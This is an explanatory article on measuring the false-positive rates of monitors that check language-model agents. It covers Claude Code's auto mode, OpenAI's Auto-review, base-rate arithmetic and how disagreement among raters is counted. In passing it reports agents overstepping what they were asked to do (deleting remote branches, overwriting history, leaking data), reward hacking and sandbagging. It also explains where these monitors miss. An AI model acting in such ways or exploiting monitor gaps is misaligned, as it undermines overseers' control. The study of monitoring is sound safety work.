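# Measuring the false-positive rate of monitors that watch language-model behaviour

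## What a monitor does and what counts as a false positive

A behavioural monitor is a program that checks what a language model writes or does and flags responses that fall short of a stated standard. The monitor is often a language model itself. The standard may concern quality (careless code), conduct (cheating on a test) or authorisation (deleting files that nobody asked the model to delete). A response that falls short of the standard is called degraded, and one that meets it in its context is called acceptable. A false positive is a flag on an acceptable response, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that the monitor flags.

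Much of the current interest in such monitors comes from the use of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. An agent can take hundreds of actions in one session, and people don't want to approve each one by hand. Nearly all of those actions are acceptable, so even a small error rate on them can produce many false positives.

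### One action from start to finish

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. In "auto mode", a monitor decides whether to allow these actions instead. Anthropic describes how this works in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. New sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode since August 14, 2026, unless the user had chosen another default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

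In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent lists the branches on the remote server, builds a pattern that matches the old ones, and issues a command to delete them. Fixed rules immediately allow harmless actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, so only actions like the remote deletion reach the monitor. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are just the commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue for approval, and removes the tools' output because it can include instructions planted in web pages and files.

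The monitor then works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, having been instructed to err on the side of blocking. It reviews the same input again only if that verdict is to block, this time reasoning in writing before it answers. In this case it blocks the action because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent receives the denial with a reason and looks for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user.

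If the user did mean the remote branches, that same denial is a false positive. Nothing in the command itself settles the matter.

What the monitor reads directly affects such errors. Anthropic tried a version that received only tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for because its input no longer included their requests. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) studies monitors for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) and varies their input. The monitor judges a run either from the task and the agent's final report, or from those plus the complete log of actions and results. A false-positive rate applies to a particular monitor with a particular input, and may change if either does.

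Auto mode's monitor outputs yes or no. Many others produce a score, and an operator sets the threshold above which a case is flagged. An instruction to err towards blocking has roughly the same effect as a low threshold. A flag may block the action, attach a warning, or queue the case for a person to read.

### Monitors that compare with a baseline

Some monitors flag changes between this week's activity and last month's, or between a new model version and its predecessor, rather than judging each item against a fixed standard. This distinction is an old one in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) separates policy detection, which looks for behaviour defined in advance as undesirable, from anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual for the subject.

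For an anomaly monitor, a false positive is a harmless change that the monitor flags. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports an example from a healthcare security leader, in which an authorised user may access the systems several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year. A monitor that treats the return as suspicious flags someone who is doing their job. The article covers a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI, whose respondents named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as the most common obstacles to wider use of baselines. The false-positive rate for such a monitor is measured per comparison rather than per response, so it also depends on how often someone makes a comparison.

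### The four outcomes and the rates

For a monitor that judges single items there are four possible outcomes.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded response | True positive | False negative (a miss) |
| Acceptable response | False positive | True negative |

Four quantities follow from the counts in these cells:

- Detection rate: true positives divided by all degraded responses. The remainder is the miss rate.
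- False-positive rate: false positives divided by all acceptable responses.
- Precision: true positives divided by all flags.
- Base rate: degraded responses divided by all responses.

The detection rate and the false-positive rate each use counts from only one row of the table, so a change in the base rate (the proportion of degraded responses) does not by itself alter them. Precision uses counts from a column, which combines the rows, so it changes whenever the base rate does.

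Published work uses the term "false-positive rate" loosely. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from agent safety monitors concerned safe trajectories (a trajectory is the record of an agent's steps through a task). They call this a high false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that are false, or one minus precision. A monitor that is wrong in half of its alarms might flag 0.1% of acceptable trajectories or 30% of them, depending on how many degraded trajectories it also sees.

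Lowering the threshold catches more degraded responses but also flags more acceptable ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It starts where the monitor flags nothing and ends where it flags everything. Axelsson gives the example of a detector that calls everything with a large red nose a clown. Such a detector finds all the clowns but also flags Rudolph the reindeer.

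The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen degraded response scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested monitors on transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). These scores are high, but an operator has to pick one point on the curve. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best monitors METR tested caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs.

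Anthropic's first stage alone flagged 8.5% of benign actions, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had overreached. Adding the second stage lowered the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The miss rates are much rougher than the false-positive rates because they are based on only 52 overreaching actions.

Changing the monitor can shift the whole curve, for better or worse. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 responses, half of them benign. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation was moderate (−0.54), which leaves room for many models that did worse than another on both counts. When the prompt required the monitor to quote evidence for a verdict of misbehaviour, it missed fewer violations of safety rules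 and permissions, but false alarms in that category rose sharply.

### Why a small rate can still swamp the true flags

Suppose a model gives 1,000,000 responses a week, of which 1 in 1,000 is degraded. A monitor with a 90% detection rate flags 900 of the 1,000 degraded responses. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable responses.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
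|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

With base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the general formula is:

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

When b is tiny, the term (1 − b)·f dominates unless f is tiny too. Raising the detection rate to 100%, with f still at 1%, would only increase precision from 8.3% to 9.1%. A higher base rate helps much more. If 1 in 50 responses were degraded, the same monitor at f = 1% would have a precision of 65%. A precision figure quoted without the base rate therefore leaves out the number that affects it most.

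Axelsson brought this argument to computer monitoring by applying the underlying fallacy, known from probability theory, to intrusion detection. (A journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, appeared in 2000.) He imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000 records. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are correct. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are correct, and Axelsson wrote that by then "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". He doubted that any detector could achieve a rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch at least half of the intrusions.

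He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, and the 1 in 1,000 above is one too. The structure of the argument does not depend on either figure.

### Per action, per session

A rate has a unit. If a monitor checks every action, and each acceptable action has probability f of a false flag, then a session of n acceptable actions contains at least one false flag with probability:

1 − (1 − f)^n

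At Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one false positive, and a session with 200 has a 55% chance. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they probably aren't, because a monitor that wrongly flags an unusual but permitted command will flag it each time the agent repeats it. This concentrates false positives in fewer sessions, so the formula overstates the share of sessions affected.

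Per-session figures from real use are hard to interpret without this arithmetic. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, saw a denial in about 10% of its sessions. A false-positive rate of 0.4% per action would be enough to produce that figure if each session had about 26 checked actions. The figure therefore can't show on its own that the monitor is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, though Anthropic cites it as evidence of this.

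*E-valuator* (2025) addresses the same gap for verifiers, models that score each step an agent takes. These scores carry no guarantee about the error rate when used to flag a whole trajectory. The paper defines the false-alarm rate as the probability of flagging a trajectory that succeeds, and offers a statistical test that controls this rate.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a restricted environment called a sandbox, and a second agent, Auto-review, approves or denies requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review, where Auto-review denied 7. That is about 1% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. The post reports approval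 rates on both bases, 99.1% and 99.93%. Both are correct, but the denial rate is about fourteen times lower on the second basis because it includes the 9,280 actions that Auto-review never judged.

Even with the unit fixed, acceptable responses are of different kinds. *Hacking or Just Failing?* counts false alarms separately for honest successes and for honest failures, where the agent tried properly but did not complete the task. A pooled rate would change with the proportion of failures in the sample, even if the monitor stayed the same.

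### What a false positive costs

In auto mode, a false positive usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the denial and tries something else. Anthropic designed it this way because even a 0.4% false-positive rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false positive ended the session. But when no user is present to take over, repeated denials end the process, so a run left going overnight may have stopped by morning. In the Codex snapshot, the agent took a safer alternative after 4 of the 7 denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

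Somebody has to spend time on each flag that goes to a review queue. In the worked example, at five minutes per flag, reviewing the 9,990 false flags takes about 830 hours a week, or the work of some twenty full-time reviewers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, two reviewers would be enough. Some operators keep the queue far shorter than this. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. Even if all of those alerts had been false, the false-positive rate at that severity would be at most about 1 in 10,000.

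Whether a flag is worth raising depends on what a correct one saves. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for an automated code reviewer. The expected value of a finding is the probability that it is correct times what it saves, minus the effort of human checking, minus the probability that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. If checking takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 5, and a correct finding saves two hours, the reviewer breaks even at a precision of 12%. In the worked example, the monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision below 12%, and the one with a rate of 0.1% is well above it.

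False alarms also lead people to ignore the monitor, an effect the formula leaves out unless its last term is interpreted broadly. Axelsson expected a security officer to learn to ignore all alarms even when there were few enough to investigate every one. The OpenAI team accepted a lower detection rate in its code reviewer because users bypass a noisy system. Permission prompts have already had this effect on users of coding agents. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switched to a mode with no enforced limits, or who allowed every command beginning with the word "python".

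The false-positive rate divides by the number of acceptable responses, so all of these calculations assume that someone has sorted the acceptable responses from the degraded ones. For Auto-review, OpenAI measured approval against requests that users had approved. Yet when Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% of them refused it. If user approval is the reference, some of the monitor's "false" positives will be dangerous actions that a tired user approved. Expert labels are better, but competent judges can disagree, and Yang and colleagues concede that the field lacks fully verifiable labels of misbehaviour.

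## The rate when judges disagree about what is acceptable

A response is contested if competent, informed judges disagree about whether it is acceptable, or if the standard does not settle the question. Monitors tend to flag contested responses far more often than clearly acceptable ones, so even a few can multiply the false-positive rate, depending on how the evaluator counts them.

### Why judges disagree

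Sometimes the standard does not cover the case. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that does not specify whether a model may quote such language for teaching. Agents raise harder cases. The Indian Express reported on an OpenAI agent asked to summarise public data on medical spending. When the agent could not get access to the Australian Medicare website by one route, it tried another. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told the paper that a monitoring system should treat this pattern as a red flag. But Claude Code's auto mode relies on agents trying a different route after a denial, so the pattern alone can't make an action degraded. Unless the standard specifies which retries an agent may make, each judge has to supply a rule. Arora warns that monitors will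 then check against "a vague, unwritten sense of 'good behaviour'".

In other cases the standard is clear, but the judge can't see a fact the verdict depends on. Whether an agent should have deleted the remote branches depends on what the user meant by "clean up old branches", and more judges reading the same log won't know that either. Papers use "ambiguity" for both problems. Oesterling and colleagues apply it to gaps in a policy's wording, whereas *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* reserves it for missing context and calls a poorly defined concept "vague".

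Judges who read the same conversation can also disagree because they hold different principles. In one conversation that Oesterling and colleagues examined, the user claims that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot later replies kindly, talks about the wonders of nature, and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Some people find this an acceptable change of subject, while others think a chatbot should not leave the claim unchallenged.

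Reviewers label code as either acceptable or degraded, but severity is a matter of degree. A reviewer may accept a program with one duplicated function and reject a program with ten, but no particular duplicate turns acceptable code into degraded code. Two reviewers who would rank a hundred programs in the same order can still choose different cutoffs.

Judges also make clear mistakes. Oesterling and colleagues studied DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that more than a hundred people rated for safety. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user had written. Language models that act as judges are also inconsistent. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), each judge model scored the same response ten times with some randomness in its output. At least one score in five differed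 from the judge's own most frequent score. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measure the same kind of inconsistency across several text-generation tasks. Some of this inconsistency may not be error, since a response that gets varying scores from a judge whose scores are otherwise steady may be close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

Judges may disagree because some make mistakes, because the policy has gaps, or because their values differ. Only mistakes are noise around a true answer, and a larger panel will usually outvote them if judges make them independently. With the other two causes, a larger panel measures the split more precisely but doesn't settle which side is right. Oesterling and colleagues therefore recommend training and quality control for mistakes, clearer wording for gaps in the policy, and deliberation where values differ. They add that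 the last two causes are often hard to separate, because whoever clarifies the wording has to choose between values.

### Four ways to count a contested response

An evaluator can record the disagreement by replacing the yes-or-no label with p(x), the share of competent judges who would call response x degraded if they all saw the same material. This share is near 0 for a clearly acceptable response, near 1 for a clearly degraded one, and in between for a contested one. The evaluator also has to choose who counts as competent, and a different population of judges may give a different p(x).

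Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 responses:

- 900 are clearly acceptable, and it flags 9 of them.
- 60 are contested, with judges evenly split on each, and it flags 30 of them.
- 40 are clearly degraded, and it flags 36 of them.

The evaluator can count the contested responses as acceptable, count them as degraded, leave them out, or count each as half acceptable and half degraded.

| Contested responses | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision |
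|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as acceptable | 39/960 = 4.1% | 36/40 = 90% | 36/75 = 48% |
| Counted as degraded | 9/900 = 1.0% | 66/100 = 66% | 66/75 = 88% |
| Left out | 9/900 = 1.0% | 36/40 = 90% | 36/45 = 80% |
| Half weight to each side | 24/930 = 2.6% | 51/70 = 73% | 51/75 = 68% |

The monitor did exactly the same thing in all four rows, yet its false-positive rate varies by a factor of four.

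Leaving out the contested responses makes both rates look better. It gives the monitor the low false-positive rate from the second row and the high detection rate from the first. The same would happen with most monitors, because one that works at all will probably flag contested responses more often than clearly acceptable ones and less often than clearly degraded ones. Counting the contested responses as acceptable then raises the false-positive rate, and counting them as degraded lowers the detection rate.

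Half weights are a special case of weighting each response by p(x). If m(x) is 1 when the monitor flags x and 0 when it doesn't, then:

false-positive rate = Σ (1 − p(x))·m(x) / Σ (1 − p(x))

detection rate = Σ p(x)·m(x) / Σ p(x)

Suppose we pick a response at random and then a judge at random. The first formula, the weighted false-positive rate, is the probability that the monitor flagged the response, given that the judge calls it acceptable. When every p(x) is 0 or 1, both formulas reduce to the ordinary rates.

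The weights affect the measured rates when judges lean one way. Suppose that p(x) is 0.7 for each of the 30 contested responses that the monitor flagged and 0.3 for each of the 30 that it let pass. The false-positive rate is then 1.9% and the detection rate 81%. If the monitor had flagged the other 30 instead, the figures would be 3.2% and 64%. Weighting by p(x) therefore gives better figures for a monitor whose flags follow the judges' leaning, whereas weighting every contested response by one half gives 2.6% and 73% in both cases.

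How contested actions are counted matters more for a monitor with a very low error rate. Suppose a monitor matches Anthropic's 0.4% on clearly acceptable actions, 1 action in 100 is contested, and the monitor flags half of the contested ones. Counting the contested actions as acceptable would more than double its false-positive rate, to about 0.9%. Improving the monitor on the clear cases could not bring that rate below 0.5%.

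Small panels can miss disagreement about a response. If judges in general are evenly split on whether a response is acceptable, a panel of three will still be unanimous a quarter of the time, and the response will look uncontested. A panel of five will be unanimous about 6% of the time.

### What a forced choice conceals

A p(x) of 0.5 can arise in two ways. Half the judges may be sure that the response is degraded, while the other half are sure that it is acceptable. Or every judge may think that either verdict would be reasonable, and pick one because the form offers no third option.

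*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when evaluators ignore this difference. It covers language models that rate other models' outputs, which include most behavioural monitors. Evaluators usually validate such a judge by collecting several human ratings for each item, combining them into a single "gold" label, and checking how often the judge agrees with it. This assumes that each item has one correct rating. The paper calls it rating indeterminacy when the criteria allow several valid readings, so that a rater may consider more than one rating correct.

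The paper distinguishes two ways of asking for a rating. In a forced-choice question, the rater must select one option, while in a response-set question, the rater selects every reasonable option. If the options are "yes" and "no", the response set can be yes alone, no alone, or both, but a forced choice can't record "both".

Guerdan and colleagues describe how the lost information disappears with a simple model:

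O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the distribution of response sets that raters would consistently give if they worked carefully. E contains the probabilities of slips, such as overlooking a reasonable option. F contains the probabilities that a rater picks each option when they must reduce a response set to one answer. O is the distribution of forced choices that the evaluator sees.

The evaluator can't tell from O, the judges' forced choices, which verdicts each judge finds reasonable. If 40% of judges call a response degraded when they have to choose, that could mean that 40% find it plainly degraded and 60% plainly acceptable, or that all of them find both verdicts reasonable and 40% happened to choose "degraded". Infinitely many mixtures of such judges would produce the same 40%.

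The paper summarises what is missing in a parameter β. If "degraded" is the option of interest, β is the probability that a judge who chose "acceptable" would also have accepted "degraded" as reasonable. Assuming that judges always consider their own choice reasonable, the share of judges who find "degraded" reasonable is:

p + β(1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and β = 0.3, this comes to 0.51. So 70% of judges call the response acceptable when forced to choose, but 51% would accept the verdict that it is degraded. A flag on this response is a false positive by majority vote, but a true positive if the standard is that at least half of the judges would accept "degraded" as a reasonable verdict.

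Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this affects validation on 11 rating tasks, with 9 commercial language models as judges. The tasks concerned properties such as relevance, fluency, coherence, factual consistency and toxicity. Much of the material came from existing datasets on whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI, MNLI and α-NLI) and on summary quality (SummEval and QAGS). Each item had at least three human ratings. The team sampled each model ten times per item and used both forced-choice and response-set prompts.

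They then selected the best judge according to each of several common measures of agreement with people, and tested it on two tasks. The first was content filtering, in which the judge decides whether to allow or suppress an output, much as a blocking monitor does, and is scored on the share of items where its decision matches the human one. The second was estimating how many of a model's outputs have some property. Judges selected by standard validation with forced-choice ratings performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response-set ratings.

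Two judges can agree completely on which verdicts are reasonable and still answer a yes-or-no question differently, because they resolve indeterminate cases differently. In the preprint *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, the estimated β for the fluency of summaries ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. In the same task, one agreement measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. Relying on that measure added 28 percentage points of error to the estimated share of fluent summaries. Newer models would face the same problem because it comes from the question the evaluator asks.

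The 31% is a worst case, and it also depends on assumptions about the human response sets, which nobody observed. The datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so Guerdan and colleagues reconstructed the response sets for different assumed values of β, over the range they had measured in the models. If people rarely see both options as reasonable, the human β is close to zero and the gap shrinks, though some wrong rankings remained even at zero. Guerdan and colleagues also assumed that all raters turn a response set into a single answer in the same way, which may not be true.

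The remedies take less work than assembling a large panel of judges. An evaluator can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If that isn't possible, raters can give response sets. For existing forced-choice data, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings on a small subset and using them to estimate F. A subset of 100 items worked almost as well as complete information. If this isn't possible either, they found that it usually helps to compare the whole distribution of human votes with the judge's distribution, rather than only the winning labels.

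A team that evaluates a monitor can ask each reviewer whether a competent colleague could reasonably call the response acceptable, and whether one could reasonably call it degraded. A reviewer who answers yes to both has identified a contested response. If reviewers had to choose one verdict, the team could identify contested responses only by having many reviewers judge each one and checking whether they disagreed. Reviewers may need more time per response, since they have to consider both verdicts.

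### Disagreement about safety in conversation

Much of the evidence that competent people differ systematically comes from safety ratings of chatbot conversations. The standard early example is *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the part of the dataset that the paper analyses most closely, 123 people in the United States, recruited for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, each rated the same 350 conversations. The team removed 19 whose work looked careless, for instance because they rushed or gave every conversation the same label. This left 104 ratings per conversation, while most projects collect three to five.

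Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" counted as an overall rating of "unsafe" from that rater. Just over 60% of the 36,400 overall ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

An expert in trust and safety also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts then checked the label. This label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true.

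Disagreement on this scale can affect a monitor's measured error rates more than its own mistakes do. Suppose the experts called half of the conversations unsafe. A monitor that perfectly reproduced the crowd's majority labels would then have a false-positive rate of 8% and a detection rate of 40% when scored against the experts. A monitor that perfectly reproduced the experts' labels would have a false-positive rate of 39% and a detection rate of 83% when scored against the crowd.

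It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from sincere differences over what is acceptable. These experts write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, so they may recognise violations that an untrained rater misses. They may also hold a stricter view of what a chatbot should say. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

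Oesterling and colleagues tried to separate them three years later. They fitted a small model to each rater's verdicts. The model represents a conversation as a list of features, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject", and learns rules that predict when the rater will call the conversation unsafe. Comparing these rules with rules learned from the expert labels indicates where the rater and the experts differ. As a test, they instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered both instructions from the verdicts alone.

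In DICES, the method identified raters who had mistakenly judged the user instead of the chatbot. It also identified raters who objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others who objected to follow-up questions that invited more talk about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues consider the raters' position reasonable because the policy did not specify whether changing the subject is enough. A flag on one of these replies counts as a false positive against the expert label, even though the flag may fit a defensible reading of the policy.

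Some differences were associated with raters' age or education. Millennial raters were more likely than older ones to object to the Mount Everest reply. Raters with a college degree objected to a conversation about tea for a cough, in which the chatbot's reply could be taken as medical advice, while those with a high-school education or less called it safe. The paper does not claim that age or education caused these differences, and it warns against using group membership to predict what an individual will think.

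Three further problems call for caution. Such models, when the team fitted them to the verdicts of five language models, correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of those verdicts, so a rule that looks distinctive may be an artefact of the fit. The DICES analysis used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for careless work, so it may exaggerate the share of plain mistakes. The method also learns only reasons to call a conversation unsafe, so it can explain why a rater is stricter than the experts, but most of the gap between the experts and the crowd arose because the crowd was more lenient.

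Language models also disagree with one another, which matters because they often supply the reference labels. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses. The dataset gives no detailed guidelines, so each model had to interpret whatever the standard left unspecified.

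*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) shows that such disagreement can be systematic. The judges rated responses on six aspects of safety and gave fairly similar ratings on violence. But in a category that included advice in regulated fields, the model Haiku called most responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. Another model, Command-A, applied a lower standard for whether a response contained enough warnings. A vote among several models would have overruled Haiku's verdicts without showing that they were wrong. An evaluator who replaces one labelling model with another could therefore change the measured false-positive rate of every monitor under test.

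Language models can't supply evidence about people. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) covers 14 areas of safety and 43,050 samples with different demographic contexts, but its raters are three language models. Its results can show whether those models respond to demographic context, but only ratings from people can show whether they respond as members of the groups would.

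### Choosing a counting rule

Majority vote is a good choice when most of the disagreement comes from mistakes. Independent mistakes tend to cancel, every response gets one label, and another team can repeat the procedure. However, a response that splits the judges 51 to 49 gets the same label as one they all agree on. The outcome also depends on who is on the panel. In DICES, 49 of the 104 retained raters belonged to Generation Z. Oesterling and colleagues compared demographic groups and found that most of them considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority considered safe. If a monitor flagged those conversations, majority vote would count the flags as false positives even though the group would consider them correct.

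An operator with the authority to set the standard can treat its written policy as final. If a company forbids its coding agents to touch production data, a violation is unacceptable even if a reviewer finds the rule excessive. The operator can also add its rulings on unclear cases to the policy, which improves with use. Treating the policy as final fits Guerdan and colleagues' advice to tell raters how to resolve indeterminacy whenever possible. But the policy determines only how actions are labelled, and users who regard the flagged actions as legitimate will still experience the flags as false alarms, however low the official false-positive rate.

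Weighting by p(x) preserves the spread of judgments. It suits a service whose users hold different standards, because it uses every response and needs no arbitrary cutoff for when a contested response becomes acceptable. However, it needs many judges per response, and the results are easy to misread because a perfect score may be impossible. In the worked example, a monitor that makes no mistakes on the clear cases and passes all 60 contested responses has a false-positive rate of 0% but a detection rate of only 57%. If it flags all 60 instead, its detection rate rises to 100% and its false-positive rate to 3.2%.

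Excluding unclear cases makes sense when an engineer wants to know whether a new version of a monitor has broken something. Nobody disputes the remaining labels, so every error is worth investigating. The evaluator should choose the exclusions before seeing the monitor's verdicts, because they may otherwise be tempted to exclude awkward false positives as unclear. They should also report the number of exclusions with the result. In the example, the excluded responses make up 6% of the sample but 40% of the monitor's flags.

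Reporting a range avoids having to choose how to count contested responses. Counting them all as acceptable and then all as degraded gives a range of 1.0% to 4.1% for the false-positive rate and 66% to 90% for the detection rate. The true limits are wider, because some contested responses could be acceptable and others degraded. If every flagged contested response were degraded and every unflagged one acceptable, the false-positive rate would be 0.97% and the detection rate 94%. In the reverse case, they would be 4.2% and 51%.

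A range this wide is of limited use for setting a threshold. It can also obscure a comparison, since the ranges for two monitors may overlap even if one does better under every counting rule. Publishing the underlying counts avoids both problems. The example monitor flagged 1% of 900 clearly acceptable responses, 50% of 60 contested ones and 90% of 40 clearly degraded ones. Readers can use these figures to calculate the result under any of the four counting rules in the table.

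## Building the set of acceptable responses

Anthropic found that the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions, while a group at two universities found 19.8%. Both figures may be right, because Anthropic tested the monitor on its employees' everyday work and the university group wrote requests whose permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse. A count such as "9 flags on 900 acceptable responses" therefore means little without knowing where the 900 responses came from.

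Evaluators usually get acceptable responses from one of three sources. They can take real traffic and assume it is benign, which shows roughly how often the monitor interrupts ordinary work. They can have reviewers label a random sample of that traffic, so that they don't have to assume it is benign. They can also collect or write difficult cases, which show what kinds of acceptable response the monitor wrongly flags but not how often such responses occur.

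### Traffic presumed benign

The simplest method is to take a log of real use, assume everything in it is acceptable, and count the monitor's flags as false positives. Degraded actions are rare, so the assumption is nearly true. The evaluator can test the monitor on thousands of cases without labelling any.

Anthropic used real traffic, the 10,000 tool calls by its employees, to measure the false-positive rate of auto mode's monitor. It measured misses on two other sets:

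- Real overeager actions: 52 actions that an employee had denied or that someone had flagged afterwards. The set is small because an agent has to try something dangerous in a real session before anyone can capture the case.
- Synthetic data leaks: 1,000 generated attempts to send private data elsewhere, such as pushing code to an untrusted server. Many of them disguise what they do.

| | False positives on real traffic | Misses on overeager actions | Misses on synthetic leaks |
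|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage flagged about 850 of the real calls. The second stage cleared all but about 40 of them, but it also cleared some dangerous actions in both of the other sets. (No whole number of actions is 6.6% of 52, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.)

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the monitor had recognised the danger but interpreted the user's words as permitting more than they did. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise an agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the monitor's instructions, but no change it tried did more good than harm.

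Anthropic does not say how it established that the 10,000 calls were benign. If it simply presumed so, some of the 40 flags may have been correct. Let c be the share of degraded calls in the log, f the false-positive rate and d the detection rate. Then:

share of calls flagged = (1 − c)·f + c·d

The share of unfiltered traffic that a monitor flags is an upper limit on its false-positive rate, f, for that traffic. Any useful monitor flags degraded calls more readily than acceptable ones, so the share is higher than f whenever the log contains degraded calls. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 calls were overeager and the monitor caught 83% of them, as it did in the set of 52. About 8 of its 40 flags would then be correct, and its false-positive rate would be 0.32%. If 48 of the calls were overeager, all 40 flags could be correct.

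Filtering the log can make the measured false-positive rate too low. An evaluator who removes every call that looks suspicious, or that an earlier monitor blocked, also removes the acceptable calls most likely to cause false alarms. Keeping only the actions that users approved would leave the set almost unchanged, because Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic.

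*SWE-BENIGN* (2026) is a dataset of 4,000 real Claude Code tool calls for measuring false positives. The calls are a random sample from 95,748 that agents made while running without permission prompts. The harm-label columns are still empty, so these calls too are only presumed benign.

Only 2,110 of these calls would reach auto mode's monitor. Fixed rules allow the other 1,890, including all 1,008 file reads. If the monitor blocked 21 of those 2,110 calls, its false-positive rate would be 0.5% of the whole set but 1.0% of the calls it judged. Anthropic does not say whether its own 10,000 calls include those that fixed rules allow, so its 0.4% could be either kind of rate.

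The traffic behind *SWE-BENIGN* is also narrow. All 95,748 calls come from 69 users, one of whom accounts for 19% of them, and five of whom account for about half. Preparing the data affected it further:

- The set leaves out calls with very long transcripts, so that every monitor under test can read every case. In the larger collection that the compiler started from, the monitor had blocked 2.2% of such calls, compared with 1.2% of the rest.
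- The publisher of the original transcripts had replaced passwords and other secrets with redaction markers. For 58% of the calls, a marker appears somewhere in the preceding text, and some monitors have commented on the markers in their reasoning.

According to the documentation, the set is suitable for comparing monitors on identical calls and for collecting examples of false positives, but the block rate should not be quoted as a monitor's false-positive rate in deployment.

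### A labelled random sample

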